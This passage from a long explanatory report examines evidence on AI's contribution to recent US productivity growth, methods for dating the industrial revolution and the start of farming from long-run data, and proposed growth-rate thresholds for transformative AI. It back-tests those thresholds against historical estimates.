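Their figure is better read as an upper limit, because software includes payroll systems and video games as well as AI, and the faster period begins five years before the release of ChatGPT. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup mostly predates generative AI.

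Even the size of the pickup depends on which years are compared. Syverson compares growth of 1.5% a year in the 2010s with 2.2% since mid-2022, an increase of 0.7 percentage points. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares 1.3% in 2013–19 with 2.4% since 2022, an increase of 1.1 points. Only the second comparison would meet a threshold of one extra point of growth.

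The pickup in productivity growth shows little sign of a technological surge when split into its parts. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) compares 2010–19 with the period from 2023 to mid-2025. The contribution of capital per hour rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year and that of labour quality from about 0.2 to 0.4, while TFP growth rose only modestly. This is compatible with CSIS's report that growth in total capital has slowed, because growth in hours worked has also slowed sharply, so capital per hour can still grow faster. CSIS also cites a measure of TFP that removes the effect of working the same people and machines harder. It rose by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5%.

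If AI were behind the pickup, the industries that use it most should have improved most. Economists have tested this in several ways:

- Highfill and Samuels compared the quarter of sectors where the most firms used AI in 2022 with all the others. After 2021, TFP in the heavy users grew about 2 points a year faster than earlier trends would have predicted. When they picked the heavy users by AI use in 2018 instead, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and could have been due to chance. Both versions cover only 2022 and 2023.
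- Syverson found that sectors with more AI use had larger gains, but again the link was too weak to rule out chance. Retail weakens it, because productivity there accelerated strongly although few retailers use AI. Leaving retail out more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson acknowledges that dropping an awkward case is risky.
- Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, sorted industries into three levels of exposure to AI and saw no clear change in the productivity trend of any group.
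- CSIS tried six measures of exposure, and none predicted which industries' productivity accelerated through 2024.

CSIS instead attributes the pickup to firms shedding surplus workers. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, and growth in hours later slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. Shedding them raises output per hour even without new technology, but the gain ends when the surplus is gone. This explanation fits the industry data better than AI does, but those data stop in 2024, so they can't rule out a contribution from the much wider use of AI since then.

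Researchers find clearer gains in particular tasks and firms. In *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship across the economy but gains of around 30% in two specific uses. US executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) said that AI had raised productivity at their firms, but the measured gains were smaller than those the executives perceived.

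The equation is also harder to apply to AI because most firms rent it, so the capital appears in one industry's accounts and the benefits in another's. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) propose tracking AI capital's share of national income, which corresponds to *s*ₜ in the equation, and how fast its rental price is changing, but they warn that cloud services distort both measures. Soto and colleagues point out that economists may also credit AI's gains to capital when they belong to TFP, or the reverse. Spending on building data centres has also added to GDP growth, but that doesn't show that AI's users have become more productive.

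Forecasts vary even more than estimates of the past. Bontadini and colleagues cite forecasts for the next decade that range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year. Many forecasters multiply a few assumptions. For example, if AI can affect 30% of tasks, firms find it profitable to automate 20% of those, and each automated task costs 30% less as a result, the total saving is 1.8%, or 0.18 points a year over ten years. Doubling all three assumptions would make the result eight times as large.

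Governments already rely on such forecasts. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, included an allowance for AI in its productivity forecast for the first time. CSIS calculates that the federal government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more than projected over ten years if the part of the recent pickup in productivity growth that came from slower growth in hours worked reversed completely.

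## Dating the Industrial Revolution and the start of farming from long-run data

Growth accounting starts with a technology and estimates how much it added to growth. Economic historians can also search the growth figures alone for a structural break, a date at which average growth changes. Even for Britain, which undoubtedly industrialised, the break has become smaller and harder to date as economists have heavily revised the figures since the 1960s.

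### Rostow's take-off

In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), the American economic historian Walt Rostow proposed an early numerical threshold for an industrial revolution. He divided every society's history into five stages. The central one was the "take-off", when growth becomes a society's normal condition. During take-off, investment may rise from about 5% of national income to 10% or more, and the structure of the economy changes within "a decade or two". Rostow placed Britain's take-off in the two decades after 1783, Germany's in the third quarter of the nineteenth century and Japan's in the last quarter.

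The appeal of these percentages comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose an economy needs £4 of new capital to produce an extra £1 of output a year. If it invests 5% of its income, output grows by 1.25% a year, and if it invests 10%, output grows by 2.5%. If the population is growing by 1.25% a year, output per person rises only when the economy invests 10%.

Rostow did not treat the numbers as a strict rule. Canada and Argentina had invested more than 5% before they took off because they needed so much infrastructure. In an article with the same title as the book, Rostow (1959) called the 10% definition "essentially tautological", since an economy that keeps growing will naturally invest about that much. He also argued that take-off should last about two decades because an economy has to show it can resume growing after a shock.

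Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, was Rostow's most important critic. In *Notes on the Take-Off*, Kuznets (1963) complained that Rostow had not spelled out what distinguishes modern growth from earlier kinds, and suggested several characteristics, including a high and sustained rise in output per head and a shift of workers into industry and towns. He also compared Rostow's dates with the national records then available and did not find the predicted jump in investment, which had usually risen gradually over much longer than two decades.

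Rostow later replied, in the essay *Development*, that critics had paid too much attention to total investment. He argued that take-off began in a few fast-growing industries, such as cotton in Britain, and that higher investment was at least as much a result of their growth as a cause of it. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but not of the investment threshold. If investment doubled during every take-off, the doubling could serve as a sign of take-off whether it was a cause or a result, but Kuznets had objected that investment did not double.

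In *Economic Structure and Economic Growth*, Hagen (1959) suspected that income per head had always started to rise gradually in countries with an established society, and that economists saw sudden take-offs only because they lacked statistics for earlier periods.

### Two rules based on growth per person

A later rule uses income growth instead of investment. Costa, Kehoe and Raveendranathan (2016), in *The Stages of Economic Growth Revisited*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, count a country as taking off once it completes 25 years in which income per working-age person grew by an average of at least 1% a year. Growth of 1% a year raises income by 28% over 25 years. They based the threshold on Britain, which met it between 1823 and 1848.

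This criterion can be applied directly to data, and it dates China's take-off to 1966 and India's to 1970. The Chinese date is odd because the 25 years before it included a world war, a civil war and the Great Leap Forward, but growth in the remaining years was fast enough to bring the average above 1%. The British date is 65 years after the start of Rostow's take-off, and it can't be used to test the rule because the threshold comes from British data.

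Costa and colleagues avoid the word "sustained" because growth often stops. If a country's growth later averages less than 1% for 25 years, they reclassify it as having failed after taking off.

Easterly (2005), in *Reliving the ‘50s*, tested a stricter rule. A country had to move directly from a period of roughly zero growth per person (between −0.5% and 0.5% a year) to growth above 1.5%, and stay there in every later period. Of twenty rich countries, only Japan passed. Britain failed because its growth rose from 0.3% a year in 1700–1820 to only 1.3% in 1820–70, and then fell to 1.0%. In the median rich country, growth rose in steps from 0.2% before 1820 to 0.8%, 1.3%, 1.6% and then about 2.8% after 1960.

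Five of 44 developing countries passed the take-off test. Easterly then changed the limits, allowing growth of up to 1% before the take-off and requiring more than 2% after it. Six countries passed the new version, including only two of the original five. Hong Kong, India and Singapore dropped out, while China, Indonesia, Taiwan and Vietnam came in. Such a large change in the list is a bad sign for a rule meant to identify particular events.

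Both rules use data that the economist Angus Maddison and his successors compiled, but they give opposite impressions of how common takeoffs are. Under the Minneapolis rule, less than 2% of the world's people in 2010 lived in countries that had never taken off, whereas only six of 64 countries had taken off by 2001 under Easterly's original rule. Much of the difference comes from whether growth has to start suddenly, and whether it has to last, to count as a takeoff.

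### How the British break shrank

In 1981 the economic historian Charles Feinstein estimated that British total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 0.2% a year before 1800 and 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830, a break that would have been easy to see in the data. Crafts contrasts this estimate with later research, which puts TFP growth at only about 0.3% a year from 1780 to 1830.

Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley produced most of this revision in the 1980s. Earlier estimates had given too much weight to cotton, which grew very fast but was a small part of the economy. This overstated cotton's contribution to national growth by the same proportion.

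Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated TFP growth from newer data in two ways. The usual method subtracts the growth of inputs from the growth of output. The other adds up the growth of wages, profits and rents, on the reasoning that higher productivity must end up as somebody's income. With perfect data, the two would agree. All figures in the table are in percent per year.

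| Estimate | Late eighteenth century | 1800–30 | Mid-nineteenth century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein, 1981 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Crafts, from output and inputs | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Crafts, from wages, profits and rents | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

A rule that required total factor productivity growth to double would have dated the British transition to about 1800 on Feinstein's figures. On Crafts's first set of figures, growth barely doubles, and not until 1830–60. Crafts calls this a gradual acceleration and explains it partly by the small size of the industries that changed most. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of British workers even in 1851, and steam contributed very little to growth before 1830.

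In Britain, breakthrough inventions were followed by a generation of smaller improvements, and only then by faster productivity growth. Crafts cites a study by Alessandro Nuvolari and Valentina Tartari that ranked British patents from 1702 to 1841 by a measure similar to citations. Half of the top 0.5% of patents dated from 1794 or earlier, while half of all patents came after 1823.

Although growth was slow, the British economy also became better able to withstand a rising population. Population growth rose from about 0.36% a year in 1700–70 to 1.13% in 1770–1820. Crafts calculates that, judging by earlier experience, the additional people should have reduced real wages by about 25%, but wages rose by about 12%. In 1820, someone who knew how wages and population had moved together in the past would have had good reason to suspect a change, even though average growth looked fairly ordinary.

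### Whether industrial output shows a distinct epoch

Industry grew faster than the rest of the economy, so a break in growth should be easier to find there. Crafts, Stephen Leybourne and Terence Mills applied statistical tests to an annual index of British industrial production from 1700 to 1913 and found that the trend rate of growth had increased gradually. Crafts and Mills later described the series as having breaks in the 1770s and the 1830s, with growth rising between them. If that is right, the industrial revolution was a period of about sixty years with no single moment of take-off.

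David Greasley and Les Oxley replied in *Rehabilitation Sustained* (1994) that the industrial revolution was still a distinct epoch. They looked at how long the effects of shocks lasted, as well as at average growth. If a new machine raises industrial output by 5% one year, for example, output may later drift back towards its old trend, or the gain may be permanent and later growth may build on it. Greasley and Oxley found that shocks to British industrial output had permanent effects between 1780 and 1851, but only temporary effects before and after.

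This fits the idea that innovations had unusually lasting effects during those years, and it doesn't require growth to have jumped. But a permanent change is hard to distinguish statistically from one that fades slowly, especially with only about seventy annual figures. Crafts and Mills disputed the result. Even if Greasley and Oxley are right, their test could not have detected the change early, because showing that a gain has lasted takes decades of later data.

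### Separating productivity from population

In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson extended the English productivity record back to 1250. They relied mainly on real wages and population, which historians can measure better than medieval output.

The two are connected because the amount of land was fixed. When more people worked the same land, each additional worker added less, and wages fell. In the simplest version of the method,

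*w* = *φ* + *a* − *αl*

Here *w*, *l* and *a* are the logarithms of the real wage, the labour force and TFP, and *φ* is a constant. The parameter *α* determines how much wages fall as the labour force grows. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated it from the Black Death, which reduced the population so abruptly that other influences on wages between the 1340s and the 1360s should have been minor. Their estimate of 0.70 means that halving the labour force would raise wages by about 62%.

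Once *α* is known, researchers can calculate productivity for every decade. If the population grows by 20% and productivity does not change, wages should fall by 12%. If wages stay level instead, productivity must have risen by about 14%. In the 1630s England had almost the same population and the same real wage as in about 1300, so productivity had hardly changed in more than three centuries. After that, population and wages both began to rise above the old pattern.

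Wages rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440, mostly because plague had killed so many people, so a threshold based on wages alone would have detected an epidemic rather than a technological transition. It would also have missed the early industrial revolution, because population growth made wages fall slightly between 1730 and 1800 even as productivity grew.

Bouscasse and colleagues allowed average productivity growth to change twice. They fixed one break in advance at 1810, to represent the industrial revolution, and estimated the date of the other from the data, considering years between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date was 1600, but in the simple model there is only a 59% probability that this break came before 1640 and a 73% probability that it came before 1680. They acknowledge that they use 1600 partly for convenience, although more complex versions of the model also favour it.

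The size of the later break depends on what else the model includes. The table shows productivity growth per decade.

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | From 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and a fixed amount of land | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Adds capital and the response of population to income | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Also lets land become less important after 1760 (the preferred version) | 0% | 2% | 5% |

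The first row shows a dramatic industrial revolution, with productivity growth rising to nearly 2% a year. In the last row the rate is only about 0.5% a year, and the uncertainty ranges for the two later periods overlap slightly (1–4% and 3–8% a decade). The difference comes mostly from coal. Before steam power, people got most of their energy from food, animal feed and firewood, all of which needed land. Coal made energy much less dependent on land. The preferred version counts this as a change in the structure of the economy, while the simpler versions count it as productivity.

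Bouscasse and colleagues say that the choice depends on how detailed a model one wants, but it's a serious problem for someone dating a transition. The end of dependence on land is a large part of what people mean by the industrial revolution, so a model that explains more of the revolution leaves less of it in the productivity figures.

Growth after the earlier break was 2% a decade, which adds up to about 22% over a century. Even with perfect figures, an English economist in 1700 could not have told this apart from one of Goldstone's efflorescences, the surges of growth that eventually faded. Bouscasse and colleagues find that population responded very slowly to higher incomes, so even a temporary spell of productivity growth could have kept wages high for centuries.

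Other economists' estimates differ much more. In one series, Gregory Clark estimates that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it rose by 95% between 1500 and 1850. They attribute part of the gap to an error in an earlier version of Clark's series and part to different methods. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate that British output per person had been growing slowly since 1270. Depending on the estimate used, the start of British growth could be dated to the thirteenth century, to about 1600 or to the nineteenth century.

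### World output as separate modes or a single curve

Economists who study the whole world have far fewer figures, and they disagree about whether there were any breaks in growth. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson argued that there were. He fitted estimates of world output over two million years to a series of growth modes, in each of which output grows at a steady rate until a much faster mode takes over.

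| Mode | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

In Hanson's model, the modern economy is still a mixture of farming and industry, and industry on its own would reach a doubling time of 6.3 years. World output has never doubled that quickly. The model also treats the transition to industry as smoother than the transition from hunting to farming. Farming replaced hunting, but industry worked alongside farming because industrial workers still had to eat.

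David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, fitted a single accelerating curve to world output since 10,000 BC. The idea is that a larger economy supports more people and more research, which produce more ideas, which make the economy grow faster still. Without the random shocks that Roodman included, the curve has the form

d*y*/d*t* = *cy*^(1 + *b*)

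where *y* is output and *c* and *b* are constants. If *b* is zero, output grows at a constant rate. If *b* is positive, the growth rate rises as output rises. Suppose that *b* is 1 and that output starts at 1 unit, growing by 0.1% a year. It takes 500 years to reach 2 units, another 250 to reach 4 and another 125 to reach 8. These intervals add up to 1,000 years, and at that point output would be infinite.

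Roodman's estimates gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Output can't become infinite, so Roodman took this as a sign that the historical pattern is unstable rather than as a forecast. World economic growth has also been slower in recent decades than the curve implies.

A curve of this kind has no take-off, but it can look as if it does, and the apparent date of the revolution depends on where the chart ends. In the example, output reaches 10 units in year 900 and 100 units in year 990. Growth seems to take off several centuries before the end of a chart that stops at 10 units, but only in the last century of a chart that stops at 100 units.

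Choosing between Hanson's and Roodman's accounts would require good data from before the industrial revolution. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that these data don't exist. Many of the early population figures are little more than guesses, and economists often calculated early output by multiplying these figures by an assumed income per head. Garfinkel thought the evidence for steady acceleration before the industrial revolution was weak, and a distinct change in the last few centuries was at least as plausible.

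Estimates of early populations are very uncertain. Published figures for the world in 10,000 BC range from 1 million to 10 million people. If there were 200 million people in AD 1, average growth over those ten thousand years was about 0.05% a year from the lower figure and 0.03% from the higher one. An error of that size could make an acceleration appear in the data or disappear from it. Hagen worried that missing statistics made gradual growth look sudden, but they can also make a series of sudden changes look gradual, because estimates a thousand years apart average the changes out.

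Even England's much better records don't show whether growth rose smoothly or jumped in a sharp break. World population estimates for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade, the kind of slow growth a smooth curve requires. Bouscasse and colleagues' best estimate for England is zero, which fits a sharp break, but 0.4% is well within their range of uncertainty.

### Energy, social development and well-being

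Measures other than output can show a clearer break. Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates of energy use in England and Wales.

| Year | Total energy | Share from coal | Average growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 65 | 11% | – |
| 1700 | 169 | 50% | 0.7% a year |
| 1750 | 231 | 61% | 0.6% a year |
| 1800 | 517 | 79% | 1.6% a year |
| 1850 | 1,835 | 92% | 2.5% a year |

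The growth rate of energy use more than doubled after 1750, close to the traditional date of the industrial revolution and decades before productivity growth doubled on Crafts's figures. But a threshold based on coal supplying half of all energy would date the revolution to about 1700, before Newcomen had built a working steam engine. People then burned much of the coal to heat homes and to make things like salt and glass, so coal's share of energy reflects the choice of fuel more than the use of machinery.

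In *The Measure of Civilization* (2013), the historian Ian Morris combined energy use per person, the size of the largest city, war-making capacity and information technology in an index of social development. Each of the four measures can contribute up to 250 points by the year 2000. On Morris's figures, the West scored about 43 points at the height of the Roman Empire, and China reached a similar level about a thousand years later. Neither exceeded that level until the West did in the eighteenth century. The West scored 906 in 2000.

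Breaking such a long-standing record is an attractive criterion because it excludes recoveries, as the rule in the Manifold question does, and would also exclude most efflorescences. However, the result depends on how the index is built. Morris scaled each part to modern levels, so Roman armies and writing score almost nothing compared with nuclear weapons and computers. The early scores therefore mostly reflect energy use, and the figures for ancient energy use are rough estimates.

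In *How Big a Deal Was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, plotted six measures separately: life expectancy, income per head, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. All six change enormously over the last two or three centuries, while events such as the fall of Rome are barely visible in the plots.

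The six curves are strong evidence that the industrial revolution was exceptionally important, but weaker evidence about when it happened. On a long chart they seem to turn together, although many of the improvements in life expectancy and democracy came generations after Britain's first cotton mills. The measures also changed for different reasons. Clean water and vaccines did much to lengthen lives, and democracy spread partly through political struggles and wars.

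### The start of farming

Nobody recorded output when farming began, so archaeologists date it from what people left behind, and charred plant remains are one of the best sources. When the ears of wild wheat and barley ripen, they shatter and scatter their seeds. A few plants have a mutation that keeps the ear whole, and people who harvest wild cereals tend to collect more seeds from those plants. If they sow some of the harvest, the mutation becomes more common each year. Natural shattering leaves a smooth scar and threshing leaves a rough one, so archaeologists can track the mutation's spread by counting the two types of scar at sites of different ages.

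Wild cereals could have been domesticated quickly. In 1990 Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies calculated that domestication could have happened within 200 years, and perhaps within 20 or 30, if people harvested and sowed the cereals in the right way.

The remains suggest that domestication was much slower. In *How Fast Was Wild Wheat Domesticated?* (2006), Ken-ichi Tanno and George Willcox examined wheat from sites in Syria and Turkey and found that the non-shattering form took more than a thousand years to become established. Dorian Fuller and colleagues (2009) studied rice from Tianluoshan, a waterlogged site in eastern China. The share of non-shattering rice rose from 27% to 39% over about 300 years, around 6,900 to 6,600 years ago. At that pace, the share would have taken 2,500 years to rise from zero to 100%.

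Even these figures date only one part of the start of farming. People cultivated wild plants before the plants changed, and many kept hunting and gathering long after they had crops. A threshold of 50% non-shattering grain would be precise and measurable, but it would date a change in the plant. That change might have come a thousand years after people started sowing and some time before they got most of their food from farming.

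Skeletons provide a separate date, based on population. The French demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel took the skeletons in ancient cemeteries of people who died aged 5 or over, and calculated the share who were between 5 and 19. He left out younger children because their bones often don't survive. A high share mostly indicates a high birth rate, rather than a higher risk of dying young. A fast-growing population has more children than older people, so more of its dead are young.

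Bocquet-Appel found that this share rose from roughly 20% to 30% over several centuries after farming arrived. In *When the World's Population Took Off* (2011), he estimated that women were having about two more children each. He called the change the Neolithic demographic transition. It was abrupt compared with the slow domestication of plants.

The change looks this sharp partly because Bocquet-Appel lined up the cemeteries by the number of years before or after farming reached each area, not by calendar date. Farming spread across Europe at an average of about one kilometre a year, reaching Greece by about 7000 BC and Britain around 4000 BC. On a calendar timeline of all the European cemeteries, a change that took several centuries in each place would have appeared spread over more than three thousand years. Farming also began independently in several parts of the world, thousands of years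 apart, so there is no single date for its start.

### How the answer depends on time scale

Over decades, the British figures look more like a gradual rise than a single event. Productivity growth probably increased in the seventeenth century and again in the nineteenth, but the size and date of each increase vary with the method. Over millennia, farming and industry stand out as two large changes, though the earliest figures are too poor to rule out Roodman's continuous curve. The data are good enough to establish that the world was transformed, but even the best British estimates don't date the change to within a few years.

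One way to compare the transitions is to divide the length of each by the time world output took to double before it. In Hanson's model, output doubled every 909 years under farming. If Britain's transition to industry lasted from 1600 to 1860, it took less than a third of that doubling time. Domesticating cereals took perhaps 2,000 years, but output under hunting doubled only every 224,000 years, so that transition took less than 1% of the doubling time.

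These ratios are a poor guide to how quickly the next transition would happen, because there are only two past cases and their ratios differ thirtyfold. At 3% growth, output doubles about every 23 years. Starting from that rate, a transition as fast as Britain's, relative to earlier growth, would take between six and seven years, and one as fast as the domestication of cereals would take between two and three months.

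## Growth-rate thresholds proposed for transformative AI

A transition lasting only a few years would require world output to grow faster than it ever has, so an extreme growth rate is a natural sign of one. AI researchers and economists have proposed several such rates, many of them based on the industrial revolution, after which the world economy grew roughly ten times as fast as before.

### The proposals and the reasons for the numbers

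Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, quantified Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution. By Cotra's rough figures, world output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850. Cotra therefore defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does now, assuming people used it wherever it was profitable. Since world output grows by 2–3% a year, the threshold is 20–30% a year. If such software spread that widely, world output would more than double within four years of its development.

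*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines "explosive growth" as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, the top of Cotra's range. A shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), again explains the threshold as a tenfold increase, here from the world economy's growth of about 3% a year since 1900. In the long-run series that Davidson used, annual world growth first exceeded 0.03% in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so 30% would be the next tenfold step.

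Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, made the 30% threshold more exact by comparing output with its previous peak, as the Manifold question does. They also accepted only figures from statistical agencies that measure output at least as well as those in today's richest economies do, which includes counting new kinds of product and collecting prices often enough.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* bases its threshold on productivity instead of output, requiring TFP growth of at least three to five times the historical average. Wladawsky-Berger reports that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal suggest AI could cause such growth through new goods and production methods, much more abundant cognitive labour, or new kinds of economic organisation. These are reasons to think the threshold is reachable, but they don't explain why the multiple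 should be three or five rather than two or ten. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal were more cautious in an earlier draft, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. They listed 30% output growth as one of many possible markers and doubted that any single indicator would have a sharp boundary.

Paul Christiano's test measures how suddenly growth accelerates. As quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), a takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He argued that less powerful AI will come before extremely powerful AI, and will be enough to produce growth of perhaps 50% a year before anything produces 100%. He expected the gap between the two to last years.

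The table puts the proposals on one scale. The TFP row uses an assumed historical average of 1% a year, because the definition doesn't specify one.

| Proposal | What grows | Annual growth | Doubling time | Actual or possible growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | TFP | 3–5% | 14–23 years | Actual |
| Christiano, the slower doubling | World output | 19% on average | 4 years | Actual |
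| Cotra | World output | 20–30% | 2.6–3.8 years | Possible |
| Davidson; Erdil and Besiroglu | World output | 30% | 2.6 years | Actual |
| Christiano, the faster doubling | World output | 100% | 1 year | Actual |

The TFP threshold is by far the lowest, even when converted to output growth. Higher productivity makes investment more attractive, so in standard growth models output per worker eventually grows faster than TFP. If workers receive 70% of national income and TFP grows by 3–5% a year, output per worker eventually grows by about 4–7% a year. An economy could therefore meet this definition of transformative AI while growing at less than a quarter of Davidson's rate.

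### Possible growth and actual growth

Cotra's condition that people use the software wherever it is profitable makes a large practical difference. Suppose AI could raise world growth to 25%, but governments kept it out of hospitals, construction and transport, and growth reached only 5%. Transformative AI would exist by Cotra's definition, but Davidson's explosive growth would not have begun. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short online post, describes a common worry that governments will stop AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine, so very capable AI could exist without making everybody rich.

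The condition removes this problem but creates another, because nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown under different rules. Someone would have to calculate it from a model, and the answer would depend heavily on the model's inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu provide a simple model in which AI systems can do everything an average American worker does. Technology stays the same, and growth comes only from building more AI workers and more ordinary capital. Their result implies that

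growth ≈ 30% × (*s* / 0.2) × ($15,000 / *c*)^0.7

where *s* is the share of output that people save and invest, and *c* is the cost in computing and electricity of building one AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate this cost at about $15,000, from the price of computing in 2023 and a guess at how much computation the human brain does. With a saving rate of 20%, growth comes to 30%. If an AI worker cost $30,000 instead, growth would be about 18%, which is below Cotra's range. Two economists who agreed about everything except a factor of two in cost could disagree about whether transformative AI existed.

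Forecasts also suggest that AI could make very fast growth possible without producing it. According to Davidson, Cotra gave a roughly 80% chance that somebody would develop transformative AI by 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson gave only about a 30% chance of explosive growth this century, even assuming sufficiently advanced AI arrives. The difference between possible and actual growth could explain this gap, though the two forecasters may disagree for other reasons.

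### Back-testing the three-to-five-times rule

A rule based on a multiple of past growth can be applied to any period with productivity figures. The next table applies it to estimates from earlier sections, comparing growth before and after each supposed transition.

| Estimate of TFP growth | Before | After | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein, Britain, before and after 1800 | 0.2% a year | 1.3% a year | 6.5 | Passes |
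| Bouscasse and colleagues, England, simplest model | 4% a decade | 19% a decade | 4.8 | Passes at three, fails at five |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, England, preferred model | 2% a decade | 5% a decade | 2.5 | Fails |
| Crafts, Britain, late eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries | 0.32% a year | 0.64% a year | 2.0 | Fails |
| David and Wright, American manufacturing, before and during the 1920s | Under 1% a year | Over 5% a year | Over 5 | Passes, in one sector |

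The rule does not detect Britain's industrial revolution on the best current estimates, although this is the event that transformative AI is supposed to match. It would have detected the revolution on the figures Feinstein published in 1981, which economists later revised.

Relative thresholds are especially sensitive to revisions because the baseline is often tiny. If Feinstein's estimate for the years before 1800 had been 0.3% a year instead of 0.2%, the ratio would have dropped from 6.5 to 4.3, and Britain would have missed a fivefold threshold. A tenth of a percentage point is well within the error of any eighteenth-century estimate. Bouscasse and colleagues' uncertainty ranges for English productivity growth in their preferred model are 1–4% a decade before 1810 and 3–8% after, so pairing the extremes gives anything from a slight slowdown (a ratio of 0.75) to an eightfold increase.

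A baseline of zero causes the opposite error. Bouscasse and colleagues' best estimate is that English productivity did not grow before 1600 and then grew by 2% a decade. Any growth exceeds any multiple of zero, so under the rule, growth of 0.2% a year in the seventeenth century would have counted as a transformation. Adding an absolute minimum, such as one extra percentage point of growth a year, would prevent this. But growth after 1810 rose by only about 0.3 points a year in their preferred model, so that minimum would exclude the industrial revolution.

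American manufacturing easily meets the threshold of three times the historical average growth rate, but a definition of transformative AI presumably refers to a whole economy. Total factor productivity in the American private economy grew by about 2% a year in the 1920s, which would meet the threshold only if the historical average had been below 0.7%. A rule that accepted single sectors would probably produce frequent false alarms, since some industry is usually improving much faster than it used to.

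Modern figures are better than historical ones, but statisticians still revise them. A contract based on this rule would need to specify the baseline years and which data release to use. Cotra's tenfold rule avoids the British productivity problem only because it uses world output. Its success with the industrial revolution doesn't test the rule, because the tenfold figure comes from that revolution.

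### Back-testing Christiano's test

AI Impacts checked whether world output had ever doubled in less than a quarter of the time any earlier doubling took. The only clear case was between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years and every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000. A probable second case came just before, when output doubled in the 6,000 years after 10,000 BC, with no sign that any earlier doubling had taken 24,000 years or less. These dates are close to the start of farming and its early spread.

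The industrial revolution is not on the list because, although world growth sped up enormously, the steps were small enough for a slower doubling to finish before each faster one. By this measure the start of farming was abrupt and industrialisation was gradual, which agrees with Hanson's view that farming replaced hunting more sharply than industry replaced farming. The farming result is weak evidence, however, because estimates for those millennia are so sparse that a slow doubling could easily be missing from them.

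Christiano's test can classify a transition as gradual without identifying when it happened. It can also classify smooth progress in AI as sudden, a possibility raised in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. One reply to it gives an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output is 100 units and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 units to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, AI output had grown from about 1 unit to 100, so the total had already roughly doubled. A little growth in human output completes that doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

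The result changes if AI output grows fivefold each year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 33 units to 167, taking the total from 133 to 267. In the four years before that, the total rose by only about a third, or about half if human output was growing by 3% a year. The takeoff therefore counts as fast, even though AI output grew at a steady rate. Takeoffs start to count as fast when AI output grows about threefold each year, so the test mostly measures how fast AI output grows and only indirectly whether progress was smooth.

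### Which prices to use

All the output thresholds are based on the assumption that large improvements in technology will cause large increases in real GDP. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, argues that they might not, because goods that become very cheap can almost disappear from real GDP.

In Wentworth's example, an economy makes 3 units of apples and 3 of brass, each selling for $1. A much better way to make brass then cuts its price to $0.10 and raises production to 15 units, while nothing changes for apples. At the old prices, output rises from $6 to $18, a factor of 3. At the new prices, it rises from $3.30 to $4.50, a factor of 1.36. Both calculations are correct, so whether output has doubled depends on which prices are used.

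Wentworth argues that long-run real GDP figures resemble a calculation that values goods at new prices. American real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960, while the price of a transistor has fallen perhaps a trillionfold. At 1960 prices, the chips in one laptop would be worth billions of dollars. Real GDP therefore mostly reflects the goods whose production has changed least, and Wentworth concludes that it could look smooth even after a huge jump in AI.

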